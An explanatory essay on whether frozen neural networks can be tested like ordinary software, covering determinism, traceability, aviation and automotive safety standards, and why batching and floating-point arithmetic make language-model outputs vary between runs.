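# Can a trained neural network be tested like code? Determinism, specification and test coverage

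## What a frozen network is, and the argument that it can be tested thoroughly

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers, and developers usually stop changing them before the product ships. A network whose numbers stay fixed while it is in use is called a *frozen network*. Every user gets an identical copy that doesn't wear out, unlike physical equipment, which varies slightly from unit to unit and ages.

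One can argue from these facts that people can test a frozen network more thoroughly than they can test a machine. This argument matters to anyone who must decide whether such a network may advise a pilot, read an X-ray or pick out a target, and regulators already rely on part of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, which have finished training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA's first approvals will concentrate on learned systems.

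### Weights, training and tokens

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*. They belong to small units of arithmetic called *neurons*, which are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. In one widely used type, according to Urban's *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, the neuron outputs the larger of its sum and zero. Neurons between the input and the output are called *hidden* neurons.

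A toy network with one input and two hidden neurons fits on a line:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

The first hidden neuron multiplies x by 1 and adds nothing. The second multiplies x by −1 and adds 1. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is the sum of the two. For an input of 0.5 the first neuron gives max(0, 0.5) = 0.5, the second gives max(0, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and so f(0.5) = 1. Other inputs are just as easy to work out by hand:

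| Input x | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When x is from 0 to 1, the output is exactly 1, because the output there is x + (1 − x). Outside that range, the output rises in both directions. Larger networks are built the same way, though a large language model has billions of weights and this toy has only a handful. *When to Trust AI* (2023) defines a network in general as a function from a list of n numbers to a list of m numbers, computed layer by layer. A photograph, for example, enters as a long list of pixel values.

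The toy network needed no training because its weights are simple enough to write down, but for a real task nobody knows good weights in advance. In the most common form of training, developers collect examples, each pairing an input with the output they want, and start from arbitrary weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the wanted ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this many times. Developers keep back some examples, the *test data*, to see how the finished network does on inputs not used in training.

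Running the finished network involves no such adjustment. The software company Palantir made a point of this when it wrote to a parliamentary inquiry on autonomous weapons. The phrase "machine learning" leads lay observers to picture a system that learns continuously in the field, and Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) corrects the picture: in standard practice models "lock in a set of parameters" after training and keep them until the next update. (Systems that do learn in service exist, and almost nothing below applies to them.)

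A *language model* is a neural network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The network then computes a score for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A separate routine uses the scores to pick one, appends it and runs the network again, so a page of text takes several hundred rounds. An *agent* is a language model with added software that lets the model's text trigger actions, such as a web search or a computer command, and feeds the results back into the model. The weights stay frozen throughout, while the input changes from round to round. A chatbot can seem to remember a remark from ten minutes ago because that remark is still in its input.

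### Faults, failures and two words that people confuse

*Testing* a system means running it on a chosen input and checking the output. A *fault* is a defect in the system, and a *failure* is an occasion when the system does the wrong thing. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure, and it may never cause one.

Engineers distinguish random failures from systematic faults. A *random failure* affects one physical unit, through wear, damage or a manufacturing flaw. A *systematic fault* is a design fault present in every copy, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. If the toy network were required to output 1 for every input from 0 to 2, it would pass a test at 0.5, but an input of 1.5 would produce 1.5 in every copy, every time. Frozen weights cannot wear out, so a network's own faults are systematic, although the chip it runs on can still break.

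The other pair of words, *deterministic* and *predictable*, causes more confusion. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever all the inputs that affect it are the same. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a deterministic algorithm in nearly those terms. A system is predictable if a person can say in advance what the output will be. The toy network is both. A network with a billion weights may be deterministic even though nobody can tell, without running it, what label it will give a new photograph.

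### The argument

In the complete form below the argument is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author, although its separate steps have defenders.

1. A shipped network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. A result from one copy therefore holds for all copies, and it does not expire.
3. Tests are cheap and repeatable, they can run in parallel, and testers can record every internal value.

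Therefore, people can test a frozen network more thoroughly than they can test physical equipment.

The first premise is almost common knowledge among people who build networks. In a newsletter, Wegner describes running a trained network as the deterministic evaluation of a function with fixed parameters. A programming exercise from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, has a program feed one small network the same input twice and report that the network is deterministic if no output number differs by more than one ten-billionth. This covers only two consecutive runs of one program, but it is the right kind of check. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, goes further, telling makers of embedded systems that freezing the weights, together with fixed memory allocation, "enforces determinism".

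Frozen weights and repeatable outputs are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, combines them in its glossary, which defines a "locked" model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input *and* does not change with use. A frozen language model that picks its tokens at random does not give repeatable outputs, and some ways of running networks on shared hardware also make outputs vary.

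If the first premise is true, the second follows because copies are identical. If f(0.5) = 1 on the developer's laptop, then f(0.5) = 1 in every copy and in ten years' time. A test result for a physical part applies only to that part at that age, so engineers must reason from a sample of units to the rest. The second premise also applies to failures. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes of UK Strategic Command told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, in its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that after a serious incident the armed forces would stop using the whole fleet of similar systems until they understood the cause. That is the only sensible response to a systematic fault, because the other copies would fail on the same input.

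As for the third premise, an ordinary laptop can run the toy network on a million inputs in a moment, and a second laptop can run another million. Each test leaves the network intact, and one row of the table above records it completely. A crash test, by contrast, destroys a car and takes readings only where someone fitted a sensor.

The conclusion's meaning depends on the word "thoroughly". If thorough testing means running more tests and collecting more data from each, the third premise is nearly enough to support the conclusion. But a regulator who asks for thorough testing wants good grounds for trusting the system on inputs that nobody has tried, and the three premises don't cover those inputs.

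### The opposite view, in Parliament

Several people at the House of Lords committee's 2023 hearings on AI in weapons held nearly the opposite view. In March, Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the committee that it was unclear whether any proven methods existed for testing "non-deterministic" systems, and that runs of the same test might give different results. In May, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked witnesses whether it was wise to send machines to war when even in a laboratory "they are not guaranteed to behave the same way twice".

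If that is true of frozen networks, the first premise fails, and so does the second, which depends on it. Much of the worry is about something other than determinism. Ovink explained that by "non-deterministic" he meant less predictable and more adaptable. A frozen network does not adapt, and it can be thoroughly unpredictable while remaining deterministic. Earlier in the same hearing, Browne had spoken of algorithms that behave differently in what people *perceive* to be identical circumstances. Two photographs of one tank, taken a second apart, look identical to a person but may differ in thousands of pixel values. They are then different inputs, so a deterministic network can label them differently.

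Professor Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the May hearing that probabilistic behaviour makes a system very hard to test. "Probabilistic" is also ambiguous here. A network that outputs "tank, 87 per cent" will output 87 per cent every time it gets that picture, because the figure is calculated rather than drawn at random. Calder's remark was mainly about whole weapon systems, with sensors that degrade, fail or mislead. She called testing the AI component on its own "a fairly well-defined concept". Her evidence therefore doesn't undermine the first premise for the component, but it offers no reassurance about the system around it.

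Others saw nothing new in principle about testing AI. Lord Grocott wondered at the same hearing whether asking if an AI weapon works was any different from asking if a machine gun works. In September Paul Lincoln, second permanent secretary at the Ministry of Defence, told the committee that the ministry would put AI through the same trials, safety case and legal review as any other technology. His claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion, because he did not say that AI would do better in that process than other equipment.

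### What the argument leaves unsaid

To get from many cheap tests to trust in untested behaviour, the argument needs three more premises, and determinism supplies none of them.

One premise is that the tested inputs represent the others. The toy network returns 1 at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a tester might conclude that it always returns 1, and would be wrong about every input outside that range. *Why Neural Network Verification?*, a guide to proving properties of networks, mainly criticizes test sets for covering a tiny part of the possible inputs, leaving the rest for an attacker to search easily. Bezzecchi and colleagues, by contrast, write that a model will respond consistently to *similar* inputs, which is a much stronger claim than the premise. Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the House of Lords committee a counterexample in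 June 2023: a system may mistake a rifle for a turtle if a few pixels are removed. In medicine, *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* argues that regulators should emphasize whether an algorithm is reliable on new data, which locking the algorithm does not guarantee.

The argument also assumes that somebody can recognise a right output. Repeating a test shows that f(0.5) is still 1, but whether 1 is what the customer needed depends on a *specification*, a statement of what the output must be or what must be true of it. Yusef described to the committee a classifier that had done all its sums correctly and decided that a cat was a dog. She feared that the same thing would happen in war, leaving civilians dead and a report from the weapon showing that its calculations had produced the answer "military base". Even a mathematical guarantee does not ensure that the specification is right.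 *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes small networks that come with a certificate stating on which inputs, and in which arithmetic, they are exact. The paper warns that a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, can be certified just as readily. The second premise therefore needs a qualification, because a correct output for a given input can become wrong even though the output itself never changes.

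Finally, testers have to be able to tell when they have tested enough. Yusef complained that companies offer "We'll test it" as an answer, when to a technologist it is the beginning of a question. Laura Nolan, a software engineer at the same hearing, pointed out that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially in systems whose parts interact and carry a state from one moment to the next. This applies directly to agents, because each output shapes the next input. When asked in May whether only a war would show if such weapons worked, Calder replied that with any system, "we just do not know" until people deploy it in the real world.

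Collins Aerospace built a compact neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at the company, describe how Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules: a description of the conditions in which the network would operate, an account of the training data, and test results against the network's requirements. The partners chose this function because little depends on it, since the network only advises and the pilot decides. The European regulator does not yet accept machine learning for functions at the two most demanding levels of safety assurance, however many tests an applicant has run.

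## In what sense a trained network is code

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its comparison with ordinary software, which also ships in identical copies and never wears out. Programmers have tested software for decades, but their methods also rely on being able to read a program, find out why each part is there, and often change one part without disturbing the rest. If a frozen network lacks these qualities, the same methods may not work for it.

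Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, offers a sensible way to compare networks with code, based on the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept means nothing more than the operations people carry out with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler is a different concept from length measured by the travel time of light. Petricek therefore asks what people do with programs, and finds that running a network is much like running a program, but that building, understanding and verifying a network differ from doing the same with a program. Five operations matter to a tester: running the system, reading it, tracing its parts to requirements, testing the parts alone, and repairing a fault without side effects.

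### The program and the weights

A shipped network consists of a list of weights and an *inference program*, which does the arithmetic (engineers call running a trained network "inference"). For the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), the list holds the weights 1 and −1 and the added constants 0 and 1. The same program would compute a different function if the list held other numbers.

The inference program is code, and ordinary tools for checking code work on it. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan describe running an industrial bug finder over the source code of YOLO, a network that recognises objects in images. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training routines, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. In a demonstration program, the display and the recogniser could access the same stored camera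 image at once, which could corrupt the image and might make the network miss an object or report one that wasn't there. They also cite an earlier study in which an invalid number passed through the software and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

These checks don't test what the network has learned. Khlaaf and Ryan note that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. YOLO could still fail to detect a cyclist even if all those bugs were fixed.

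The weights are harder to classify, but they act like a program in that they determine the output for each input. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) calls them memory rather than code, because training changes only the values of the program's variables, not the program itself. That is accurate, but something can be both data and code. A Python script is data to the program that runs it, and machine code is a list of numbers until a processor executes it. Developers can even compile a network into an executable file, which is the last step in the development process the paper describes.

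### Training as compiling

Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) makes the best-known case for calling the weights code. It contrasts two ways of producing a program. In "Software 1.0", a person writes explicit instructions, and each line narrows the choice of program until only one is left. In "Software 2.0", a person states a goal, such as matching a set of example inputs and outputs, and supplies a rough skeleton, the network's architecture. A computer then searches the programs that fit the skeleton for one that meets the goal.

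On this account, the source code is the training examples and the architecture. Training compiles this source into a binary, which is the finished network, just as an ordinary compiler translates a programmer's text into instructions for a processor. Most of the programming is collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. When the network fails on a rare case, the developers add more labelled examples of that case and train again.

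People test and rely on binaries every day though hardly anyone reads them, which answers the common objection to testing networks that nobody can read the weights. Karpathy also lists properties that make a tester's job easier. A typical network consists almost entirely of two operations, multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative numbers with zero, so programmers have few basic routines to get right. Each run uses the same amount of arithmetic and memory whatever the input, which nearly rules out endless loops and memory leaks. For a language model, this applies at most to a single round of computation, because the number of rounds depends on the text the model produces.

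He acknowledges that developers may have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one they don't. He also acknowledges that networks can fail silently, for example by picking up biases from their training data.

Training examples determine a network's behaviour less fully than source code determines a compiled program's. The rules of a programming language fix what each statement means, so a compiler that departs from them has a bug. Suppose a developer's only training examples are a few inputs from 0 to 1, each with the desired output 1. The toy network fits them perfectly, and so does a network that outputs 1 for every number. The two networks give different outputs at 3, and the examples give no reason to prefer either. A trained network may not even reproduce its training examples. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that nobody can expect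 a network to pass all its tests, because developers use networks for functions that no one can implement perfectly.

People who trust a binary without reading it rely on readable source code and a compiler that preserves the source's meaning. People can also inspect every photograph in a network's training set, but that would not tell them what the network will do with a new one.

Karpathy has since added a third stage, "Software 3.0", in a talk that Trencseni (2025) summarises in *Karpathy*. At this stage, people program a language model in English, and the prompt, the text they give it, is the source code. The weights then resemble a computer more than a program. This description suits agents, whose developers may write new instructions every week for a model that stays frozen. Each prompt is then a separate program, so a test of one prompt tests only that program, even though the weights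 never change.

### Why nobody can say what a single weight is for

In safety-critical work, programmers must be able to justify every piece of code by pointing to a requirement, which engineers call *traceability*. Usually, someone numbers each requirement and puts that number in a comment above the function that fulfils it. Aravantinos and Diehl explain that code that traces to no requirement may be useless or may do something nobody wanted, and that a requirement with no code behind it has probably been forgotten.

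DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to refine high-level requirements, such as "recognise obstacles in an urban setting", into *low-level requirements* detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code with no further information. Developers also divide the software into components, and each low-level requirement belongs to one of them.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a function worth giving to a neural network generally has no low-level requirements. If engineers could break "recognise obstacles" into steps precise enough to program by hand, they wouldn't need the network. Decades of attempts to program computer vision this way produced worse results than training did. The lack of low-level requirements therefore comes from the task, and changing the network's architecture won't fix it.

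This is convincing for vision but not for every use of a network. The altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace, described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation. Where such an algorithm exists, it can supply the right answer for any test input, so the network as a whole has an exact requirement. However, no one can trace an individual weight in the adviser to a requirement.

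A tester can run a single neuron alone, feed it numbers and confirm that the multiplication was correct. This checks the inference program, but not whether the neuron should have those weights, because there is no requirement to compare them with. Aravantinos and Diehl conclude that tests of individual parts disappear from network development, leaving only tests of the whole. Karpathy counts it as a benefit that developers can join two separately trained networks and train them further as one. This may improve the result, but it also removes the boundary at which a tester could have checked what passed from one to the other.

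Reading the weights doesn't fill the gap. Petricek observes that a person can follow every instruction of a network as it runs without understanding it any better. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, where every neuron feeds all those in the next layer, there are 100¹⁰ routes from one input number to one output number, or a hundred billion billion. Large conventional programs are hard to understand too, but somebody wrote each line for a reason and can perhaps still explain it. The reason for a weight's value lies in the whole history of the training run. Since 2018, researchers have linked some patterns of activity inside networks to recognisable concepts, but this is still far from reviewing a large network as one reviews a program.

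Aravantinos and Diehl propose instead that engineers divide the urban setting into kinds of scene, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each training image to one of them. Since developers find good architectures by trial and error, they would also have to link each version of the network to the one before and show that a chosen measure of quality had improved. The two admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. A safety conference rejected their paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer remarked that linking images to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. The criticism is fair, because developers can link images to roundabouts without testing how the network handles them.

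### Repairing one wrong answer

The toy network can also show how a repair differs in the two kinds of software. This conventional program computes exactly the same function:

```
if x < 0:  return 1 - x
if x <= 1: return 1
return x
```

Suppose again that the customer needs an output of 1 for every input from 0 to 2, so both versions fail at 1.5. The programmer changes the second line to "if x <= 2". Anyone reading the code can see that the first line still handles inputs below 0, inputs from 0 to 1 still give 1, and inputs above 2 still reach the last line. Only the outputs for inputs above 1 and up to 2 have changed, so every earlier test result outside that range remains valid.

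To correct the network, somebody has to change its numbers. At an input of 1.5 the second neuron contributes nothing, so the simplest correction is to lower the first neuron's weight from 1 to 2/3. The network then returns 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, as the customer wanted. But the same weight takes part in the calculation for every positive input, and the answer for 0.5, which used to be right, is now wrong:

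| Input x | Required output | Original network | First weight now 2/3 | Weights now 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none stated | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | none stated | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The change breaks more inputs than the table shows. Of all the inputs from 0 to 1, only 0 still gets the right answer, and the change corrects only one input between 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

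In practice, developers would retrain on the old examples together with many new ones from the whole range. Training might then arrive at the weights in the last column, 0.5 and −0.5, which give exactly 1 everywhere from 0 to 2. These weights complete the repair, but they also change the output for every input below 0 and above 2, which nobody requested. If another part of the product relied on getting 3 for an input of 3, that part would break.

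In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In their example, a model combines many input signals, and if the values of one signal start to follow a different pattern, retraining may shift the weights on all the others. They apply the principle to learning settings and the choice of training data as well. The principle is an exaggeration if taken literally, since lowering the first weight to 2/3 left every output for inputs below 0 unchanged. It is more useful as a warning to testers. We can see at a glance which outputs a change to the three-line program cannot affect, but nobody can do this with a billion weights, so every earlier result is in doubt until someone repeats the test.

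Conventional programs can be entangled too, and changing a variable that many functions share can cause errors in many places. But a programmer can search for that variable by name. A programmer can also repair a network from outside, by placing an ordinary instruction in front of it that returns 1 whenever the input is between 1 and 2. This repair is fully local and may be the best one for simple sensor readings, but it requires a description of the faulty inputs. For a mislabelled photograph, the description would have to be something like "pictures resembling this one", and recognising those is the kind of task that required a network in the first place.

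### What aviation and car standards make of it

How a safety standard classifies a trained network determines what evidence a manufacturer must produce. Under DO-178C, that evidence includes low-level requirements, traces from those requirements to the code, tests against them, and a measurement of how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. A manufacturer can't get the requirements or the traces from a network's weights, and the structural measurement means little for a network.

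The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a supplement for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), states that "Once deployed, an ML model is software". It is either correct and qualified for use, or incorrect and not qualified. The committee treats the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, separately, as equipment that fails at random. This division matches the distinction between systematic faults and random failures.

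The same presentation, however, equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. A "correct" network is then one that makes few enough mistakes, whereas a correct sorting program makes none. The committee's official description, on EUROCAE's web page *WG-114*, is also hard to reconcile with the presentation, because it says that AI systems, unlike other aircraft software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

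The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and it excludes aviation's two most demanding safety levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. It treats a model and the processing of its data as one unit, called a machine learning constituent, with its own requirements and tests. In effect, the smallest traceable part becomes the whole network instead of the line of code. The existing software and hardware standards govern how engineers build that unit into the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that testers must put the pieces together before they can confirm that the network on board behaves like the one that came out of training.

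A first ballot in spring 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own rules. It excluded levels A and B in its March 2024 guidance, citing little operating experience and the lack of an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. The agency published its first formal proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet answered them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also put a third edition of its guidance out for comment until 12 August, extending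 it to more AI techniques and to systems that operate with no person present.

None of this has solved the tracing problem. At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies the link from a system's operating conditions to its neural networks as a key remaining challenge, and notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. (That paper concerns the European framework.)

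For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, the main standard on failures of vehicle electronics, and requires manufacturers to argue from evidence that an AI component is safe enough, with much attention to the data behind the component. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, convert into a full standard or withdraw.

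The American and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, disagree about where the evidence should come from. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft aviation standard focuses on how developers build a network and neglects evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA told the September conference that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. The FAA's position is closer to the argument for thorough testing because it treats the frozen network as something people can measure.

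### Which differences matter to a tester

To test a network, a person only needs to run it and look at the output, without reading the weights or deciding whether they count as code or data. Karpathy's comparison with a binary holds in this respect, because people can also test a binary without reading it.

The lack of testable parts is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose a conventional program has ten independent parts, each of which has to handle ten kinds of input. Testing each part alone takes 10 × 10 = 100 tests, plus some to check that the parts fit together. Testing every combination through the finished program would take ten billion. Programmers can rely on the smaller number because each part has its own requirement and they can see that it doesn't interfere with the others. Neither is true of a network, so its testers must test every combination or settle for a sample. Traceability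 matters because it provides the requirements that make tests of parts worth running.

Local repair matters only once somebody finds a fault. While the weights stay frozen, there are no changes to spread. But people test partly to find and fix faults, and retraining to fix one produces a different network. Someone then has to rerun the tests, because the old results aren't evidence about the new network.

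## Does the same input always give the same output?

The argument's first premise is that a shipped network always gives the same output for the same input. If the output could change from one day to the next, a test run on Monday would be poor evidence about the network's behavior on Tuesday, even if nobody had retrained it.

Whether the same input always gives the same output depends largely on what counts as the input. If the network is treated as a mathematical function, the input is a list of numbers. When a program runs on a chip, the hardware and the software version also affect the result. In a shared online service, other people's requests can affect it too, and an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return at the time.

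### The function and the random draw

As a mathematical function, a language model, like the toy network, always gives the same output for the same input: the same input tokens produce the same scores for the next token. Its text varies because the routine that picks the next token often picks at random. A setting called *temperature* controls this. At temperature 0, the routine always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them, which engineers call *sampling*.

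Even a random draw can be repeatable. Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare a language model to a simulation that uses chance. We can describe both with probabilities, but repeating a run gives the same result if we fix the seed, the program and the way the machine does its arithmetic.

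According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern servers draw the next token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. Suppose "tea" has a score of 2.0 and "coffee" 1.5, and a certain seed adds 0.1 to "tea" and 0.9 to "coffee". "Coffee" wins by 2.4 to 2.1, and it will win every time anyone uses that seed with those scores.

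The seed is therefore part of the input. If two people ask a chatbot the same question and get different answers, that doesn't refute the premise, because their requests probably ran with different seeds. But fixing the seed doesn't always make the answers match. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results. The scores can change slightly from one request to the next because of how the computer adds numbers.

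### One machine and the order of addition

A computer only approximates the mathematical function. It stores most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately how large the number is. A computer that kept three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which 1e20 stands for 1 followed by 20 zeros:

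```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

In the top line, 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so it disappears. In the bottom line, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The company also had a computer add eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. The computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

The toy network's last step adds only two numbers, and swapping them doesn't change their floating-point sum. A neuron in a large language model may add thousands of numbers, which can be added in many orders, and different orders can give different sums.

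Language models usually run on graphics chips, or GPUs, which have many processing cores working at once. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU running a language model normally combines the cores' results in a fixed order, which programmers have found ways to do with little loss of speed. When the company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. A popular explanation for varying answers is that the chip adds up results in whatever order the cores finish, but this is true only of some GPU operations that language models don't normally use.

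On one machine, the same input generally gives the same output if the software version, the type of chip and everything else the program processes at the same time also stay the same. These conditions are easiest to meet for a small network in a controller. It usually handles one set of sensor readings at a time, with one program on one type of chip, so the additions can always happen in the same order. If its output changes when the readings and these conditions have not, engineers should suspect a broken part or a bug in the surrounding program.

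### From a busy server to a different word

An online service handles many people's requests together, in a *batch*, because this makes better use of the GPU. The number of requests in the batch can change the text that one person gets, even at temperature 0:

1. When more people use the service, the batches get larger.
2. In a large batch, each core can calculate a request's sums from beginning to end. In a small batch some cores would have nothing to do, so the program splits each long sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals.
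3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and so changes the last digits of the scores.
4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change can put the other one ahead.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the model's next input, so everything after it may differ as well.

Splitting a sum across cores can change which token scores highest. Suppose the chip keeps three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 1,000 and seven 4s. A single core starts with 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with every later 4, so the score stays at 1,000. If two cores take four numbers each, the first still gets 1,000, but the second adds four 4s and gets 16. Together they make 1,016, which rounds to 1,020. Another token with a score of 1,010 would therefore score highest if one core did the whole sum, but not if two cores shared it.

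Real chips keep more digits than this in long sums, but a model's top two choices for the next word can be almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent.

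Engineers call a program *batch-invariant* if a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the program handles with it. Most programs for running language models lack this property, although they're deterministic when the whole batch is the same. The company that runs the server can therefore truthfully call it deterministic, counting the whole batch as the input, even though a customer who repeats a request may get a different output because they can't control the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab says that services running on processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

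In some models, the other requests affect the output more directly. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and each sub-network may be able to process only a limited number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of sub-networks can then depend on what else is in the batch. A different choice means that a different part of the network does the calculation, which is a bigger change than a difference in rounding.

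### One question asked a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large language model whose weights anyone can download. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was only in wording. When the company repeated the experiment with batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical from start to finish.

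The number 80 comes from one prompt, one model and one pattern of server load, so it doesn't indicate how often other models vary. The comparison between the two kinds of code is more informative, because making the arithmetic independent of the batch removed all the variation. This is strong evidence that batch size caused it.

The engineers made the code batch-invariant by fixing the order of addition, whatever the load. An ordinary program might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 one time and split it differently the next. The new code always uses the same group size, for example 256, which gives three full groups and a last one of 232.

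This slows the program, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. After one improvement, the deterministic version took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software.

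The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on this code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent in deterministic mode. In the hardest test, the developers mixed prompts of different lengths at random and ran 50 trials. The ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. Users can also make sampled answers repeatable by setting a seed for each request.

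At release, SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or models spread over more than two GPUs, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging. Still, these projects show that service operators choose to allow variation between requests for speed, and that neural networks don't require it. A buyer who needs repeatable answers can ask for them but should expect to pay more.

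### What the variation does to test scores

Differences in wording may not matter to a tester who only counts correct answers. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They ran four models with seven or eight billion weights at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and repeated the runs with different number formats. The common 16-bit format BF16 stores 1.00012 as 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven significant digits.

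The largest differences came from *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was tested on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures were zero. The accuracy of the two non-reasoning models varied by less than 2 points in BF16 on the same test.

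On a test with 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much longer set of mathematics problems, over 90 per cent of the reasoning model's BF16 answers diverged at some point between set-ups, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. FP32 reduced the share of diverging answers to 2.2 per cent. A tester can therefore tolerate a good deal of variation when measuring an average score on a long enough test, but not when trying to reproduce a particular failure, which may disappear on a different server.

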